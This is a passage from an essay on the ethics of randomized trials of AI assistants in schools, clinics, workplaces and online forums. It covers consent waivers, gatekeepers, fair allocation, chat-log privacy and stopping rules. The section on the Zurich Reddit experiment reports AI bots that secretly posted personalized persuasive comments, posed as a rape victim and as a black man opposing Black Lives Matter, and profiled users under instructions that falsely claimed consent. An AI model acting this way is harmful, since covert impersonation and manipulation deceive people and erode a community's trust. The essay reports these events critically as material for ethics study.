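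Weijer and colleagues argue that if a trial only trains doctors, their patients aren't research participants, because the doctors must still act in the patients' interests. This argument is weaker when the trial gives doctors an AI assistant, because a conscientious doctor can pass on a software error without noticing it. In the Kenyan clinic trial, reviewers judged some of the assistant's advice unsafe.

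### Waivers and gatekeepers

Under the Ottawa Statement, researchers can ask for consent after groups have been randomized, provided they ask before the person receives the intervention or provides any data. An ethics committee may waive consent if the research isn't feasible otherwise and the risk is minimal, meaning no greater than the risks of daily life. If researchers fear that informing people will bias the results, Weijer and colleagues prefer withholding one detail, such as which arm a person is in, to skipping consent altogether.

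The 2016 international guidelines from CIOMS, a council of medical science organizations, set similar conditions and add that the research must have important social value. American federal rules also require that the waiver not harm participants' rights or welfare and that researchers inform participants afterwards where appropriate. All three sets of rules require the risk to be minimal, however important the research is.

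A researcher who tells a funder that chatbots may do lasting damage can't easily tell an ethics committee that the risk is minimal, even though most pupils already use chatbots and another one arguably adds little to the risks of daily life. The American rules also exempt some research on normal teaching practices from most requirements, but only if it is unlikely to harm pupils' opportunity to learn required material. That condition would be hard to meet in a trial that gives pupils an assistant to see whether it causes deskilling.

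A gatekeeper, such as a head teacher, can permit a school to join a trial but can't consent on behalf of its pupils. Weijer and colleagues explain that someone who consents for another person should know that person's values well, and normally does so only when the person can't decide. A gatekeeper also needs a role that gives her authority over the group, and its members must accept that authority. If a trial could substantially affect the group's interests, researchers should also consult its members, for example at public meetings, though their advice isn't binding. *What is the role and authority of gatekeepers in cluster randomized trials* argues that gatekeepers should have a more limited role, because waivers of consent and consent after the lottery already solve most of the problems that led researchers to rely on gatekeepers.

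Researchers who run trials without consent often don't explain why. *Informed Consent in Pragmatic Trials*, a survey of trials published between 2014 and 2019, found that 85% reported obtaining consent and 7% reported a waiver or no consent. The reasons researchers gave for not obtaining consent fell short of international guidance. Goldstein, Shaw and colleagues (2026) looked at stepped-wedge trials, in which every group eventually gets the intervention. Of the trials that reported on patients' consent, almost half had waived it or not obtained it, many without a clear reason. In January 2026, Goldstein and colleagues described a revision of the Ottawa Statement, the ethics guidance for cluster randomized trials, as forthcoming.

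### The Reddit experiment

*The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (Horizons, 2025) reports that researchers at the University of Zurich used AI to write comments in r/changemyview between November 2024 and March 2025. On this Reddit forum, which has 3.8 million members, people post an opinion and invite others to challenge it. The forum bans undisclosed AI, but the researchers did not tell its members or moderators about the experiment. Although the study did not randomize whole forums, it shows what can go wrong when researchers intervene in a community without its consent.

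*Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’ that deployed secret AI bots in forum* (Ho, 2025) reports that the researchers tried to use 34 accounts, but 21 had their posts hidden within two weeks. The bots posted about 1,700 comments. One bot posed as a rape victim, and another as a black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. A separate AI studied the past posts of the people the bots replied to and guessed their age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* quotes the instructions for that AI, which falsely stated that these people had given informed consent.

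A university ethics committee reviewed the plan in April 2024. It called the study "exceptionally challenging" and advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and follow the platform's rules, but its advice wasn't binding. In *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries*, Swissinfo reports the university's statement that it was not responsible because the lead researcher left in September and started the study only afterwards. The forum's moderators write in *META* (CMV Mod Team, 2025) that the researchers had planned to use arguments based on values but switched to personalized ones without consulting the committee.

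The moderators learned of the experiment in March 2025, when the researchers wrote to them. The moderators filed a complaint asking the university to apologize publicly, review how the study was approved, advise against publication, and require moderators' permission for future studies that interact with users. The university gave the lead investigator a formal warning and promised stricter review. But it said it couldn't block publication, and that doing so would be disproportionate because the risks were minimal and the insights important. The moderators told the forum's members in late April. Reddit's chief legal officer announced legal demands two days later, and the researchers decided within days not to publish.

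The researchers' main defence was that people behave differently when they know a bot may be trying to persuade them, and that people using bots maliciously wouldn't warn anyone. They pointed out that they had read every comment before posting it, that the forum's members ask for arguments against their own views, and that their 10 to 15 posts a day were negligible beside the forum's 7,000. They later apologized.

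Secrecy made the Reddit experiment with AI-generated posts more realistic, but it may also have put the forum's trust at risk. A member who learns about the bots may start to doubt every stranger on the forum, so the bots' share of posts is a poor measure of the harm. Sara Gilbert, a researcher at Cornell University quoted in Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), asked whether the forum could still serve its purpose if members no longer trusted that they were talking to people. *How Far Did They Go?* (2026), an analysis of the bots' comments, suggests that rules built around individual consent may overlook harm to a community.

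Researchers can also study covert persuasion without entering a forum. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Kalla (2026) randomly gave some of 3,160 participants a chatbot that quietly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. Over eight weeks, the chatbot shifted their attitudes by only 0.034 SD, while a single openly persuasive conversation shifted attitudes by 0.36 SD. The participants presumably knew they were talking to a chatbot, so the experiment doesn't show how persuasive a bot is when it poses as a person.

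To get the community's permission, the Zurich researchers would have had to ask the moderators and Reddit, whose rules forbid misleading impersonation. They could then have consulted members in a public thread. Members might have accepted a notice that some comments over the next few months would come from AI, with a way to opt out and a full explanation at the end. The moderators' permission would not have counted as the members' consent, so an ethics committee would still have had to approve this reduced form of consent. The researchers would probably also have had to drop the invented rape victim.

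The moderators say they would have refused this study, but they told Retraction Watch that they are happy to help researchers who approach them beforehand. Seven other Reddit communities agreed to the chatbot trial on toxic comments described earlier. A trial that needs dozens of forums could recruit some, although forums that welcome researchers may be unusual.

### Withholding AI and imposing it

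Even with everyone's consent, assigning an AI assistant to half the schools by lottery may seem unfair. If the assistant helps, the other schools miss out, and if it does harm, the researchers have imposed that harm on the schools that got the assistant.

A lottery is usually considered acceptable only while experts are uncertain which arm is better off. Weijer and colleagues also say that a trial must not deprive the control arm of effective care or programmes that it would otherwise have had. A school that was never going to buy an assistant loses nothing by being in the control arm, except through spillovers. Blocking chatbots that pupils already use is harder to justify, but it may still be acceptable because many schools restrict phones anyway and experts disagree about whether chatbots help pupils learn.

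Researchers who suspect harm will find it easier to justify taking AI away, or encouraging people to delay using it, than giving it to people who don't have it. This limits what they can learn because, as Felton argues, quitting may do little good even if joining did a great deal of harm.

The best argument for a lottery is that the alternative is often to give the assistant to everyone at once. Suppose a government plans to put an assistant in all its schools for five years. It will either raise scores by 6 points a year or lower them by 6, and nobody will notice the harm without a trial. If half the schools wait a year while researchers run one, the average school's total over the five years is:

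| | Assistant helps | Assistant harms |
|---|---|---|
| Every school gets it at once | +30 points | −30 points |
| One-year trial, then the right decision | +27 points | −3 points |

With these invented numbers, the trial loses 3 points if the assistant helps and prevents a loss of 27 if it does harm, so it is worthwhile if the chance of harm is above 10%. This assumes that a year is long enough to detect the harm and that the government would then withdraw the assistant. If ministers would keep it whatever the result, the trial only delays it for half the schools.

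People may prefer an untested rollout to an experiment. In 16 studies with 5,873 participants, Michelle Meyer and co-authors (2019) found that participants often rated an experiment comparing two policies as inappropriate, even when people found it appropriate to impose either policy on everyone without testing it.

Robert Mislavsky, Berkeley Dietvorst and Uri Simonsohn replied that averages can create this pattern even if nobody dislikes experiments. Suppose half of a school's parents think AI is harmful and rate giving it to everyone at 1 out of 5, while the other half think withholding it is unfair and rate that at 1. If each group rates the policy it prefers at 5, both policies average 3. But an experiment includes something that each parent objects to, so they may all rate it at 1. In a follow-up published in 2020, Meyer's group asked the same people about both policies and the experiment,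 and many approved of both policies but disapproved of the experiment. Some people therefore seem to object to experiments as such. This doesn't make experiments wrong, but a head teacher may face more complaints for joining a trial than for buying the assistant.

### Consent in practice

The Kenyan clinic trial had the most thorough consent process. Clinical officers gave written consent before enrolling, and patients did so before their consultation. A guardian consented for each child, and children aged 12 or over also had to agree. Patients heard that an AI tool would be assisting clinicians, but not whether their own officer had it. Agweyu and colleagues report that 322 of 10,913 eligible patients (3%) declined. Those patients presumably still saw the same officer with the same software, so declining would only have kept them out of the data.

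In Sierra Leone, Google & Fab AI obtained consent from parents and teachers, agreement from students, and authorization from the education ministry before the trial. A student who refused would presumably have had to sit out the Gemini lessons or join another class.

In the Bradford trial of social media limits, pupils can refuse to take part by not installing the app. The ISRCTN entry doesn't specify whether parents must agree too. An ethics committee approved the trial, which pays participants, in May 2026. A pupil who refuses keeps her social media, but she can't avoid the effects of her friends spending less time online.

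How researchers ask for parents' consent can also affect the results. If parents have to return a signed form, the trial may lose the families who pay least attention to school letters, and their children may be the heaviest chatbot users. If researchers enrol every child whose parents don't object, they get a more typical sample, but some parents may never have read the consent letter.

Company trials raise a different problem, because an employer can usually change its staff's software without asking them. In the Copilot experiment, each firm picked the workers who took part. Weijer and colleagues recommend that researchers discuss consent without managers present and never tell managers who refused. If researchers ask workers privately and then assign licences by lottery among only those who agree, managers can't tell whether someone without a licence refused or lost the lottery.

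A company might also call its trial an internal improvement project. Weijer and colleagues accept that a project meant solely to improve a local service generally isn't research, but they think cluster trials are research because these trials are designed to produce knowledge that others can use. American federal rules mainly cover research that the government funds or conducts, so many private tests fall outside them. Facebook, for example, covertly altered thousands of users' news feeds to see how this affected their moods. According to Swissinfo, it later admitted that it had gone about the study the wrong way.

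### Chat logs, stopping rules and funding

Researchers can use chat logs to see whether pupils ask for answers or explanations, but the logs also contain what pupils tell chatbots about their health, their families and each other. If a pupil asks how to help a friend with an eating disorder, the log contains private information about the friend, who never agreed to take part. If researchers can identify the friend, she is arguably a participant under the Ottawa definition.

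Google & Fab AI recorded every conversation and used software to remove identifying details before the analysis. In Kenya, Agweyu and colleagues had names and contact details removed before the records reached the model. Removing names may not be enough in a small school, where "the girl in 9B whose father died" identifies someone. It is safer to have software label each message, for instance as a request for an answer, and then delete the text, but researchers could then no longer check the labels or look for the chatbot's mistakes. Researchers also need to decide before the trial what to do if a log contains signs that a child is in danger.

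Trials also need a way to stop early. In Kenya, an independent safety board reviewed the data after the first 1,000 patients and could recommend halting the trial. Researchers had to report deaths and other serious events to the board within 48 hours. They set no formal rule for stopping early if the assistant proved effective, because the assistant only advised clinicians.

In a trial of spillovers, a safety board could easily miss harm by comparing users only with non-users in the same cluster. In the earlier class example, users did better than non-users in their own classes, but students in classes without AI did better than both. A board that made only the first comparison would let the trial continue. The board also shouldn't stop the trial at the first result that reaches the usual 5% threshold. If the assistant has no effect and the board checks five times during the trial, the chance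 of at least one false alarm is about 14%. A stricter threshold at each check lowers that chance but makes real harm slower to detect. Stopping also can't undo deskilling that has already happened.

Developers often pay for trials of their own products or help run them, as Google did in Sierra Leone and OpenAI did in the earlier Penda study. The Gates Foundation funded the later Kenyan trial, and OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice for it. Agweyu and colleagues report that Penda had already chosen OpenAI's model and that OpenAI had no role in the trial's design, analysis or publication. Two of the researchers held stock options in Penda.

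An outside firm can write and mark the tests, as in Sierra Leone, and registering the plan in advance makes it harder to hide a bad result. Neither step helps detect harm to people without the assistant if the plan doesn't include them. A developer has little reason to pay to look for such harm, so public funders may have to. They will still need the developer's cooperation to freeze a model or obtain chat logs, and should get a written guarantee that the researchers can publish whatever they find.

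### Designs that ease the objections

Researchers can meet some objections by changing the design, usually at a cost.

| Design | Objection it eases | Problem that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting list, where control schools get the assistant after the trial | Control schools miss out on a useful tool | If the assistant is harmful, they get it too, unless the researchers cancel the second stage |
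| Phased rollout, where a lottery sets the order | Researchers impose something on schools | Someone else has imposed it, and slow harms are hard to measure |
| Encouragement, where a lottery decides who gets an invitation or training | People can't refuse | Non-users still can't avoid spillovers, and small differences in use require a huge trial |
| Temporary block on chatbots | Researchers expose people to a suspected harm | Pupils lose a tool they may rely on |
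| Randomized saturation, where the share of users varies between classes | None, though it measures harm to non-users | Some pupils watch classmates use a tool they can't have |

A phased rollout is probably the easiest design to defend when a government has already decided to introduce an assistant but can't reach every school at once. *Revising ethical guidance for the evaluation of programmes and interventions* argues that there is little wrong with choosing the order by lottery. It also points out that the Ottawa Statement fits such cases poorly because it asks researchers to justify an intervention they didn't choose. Estonia's government could have used this argument to defend a lottery among its schools.

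The argument is weaker if the government is still undecided, or if it stretches a one-term rollout over three years to suit the researchers. Weijer and colleagues warn that a promise of later access doesn't justify denying people an effective programme they would otherwise have had. A waiting list is also an odd offer if the researchers suspect harm. They could instead promise control schools the results, and offer the assistant only if the trial finds that it helps.
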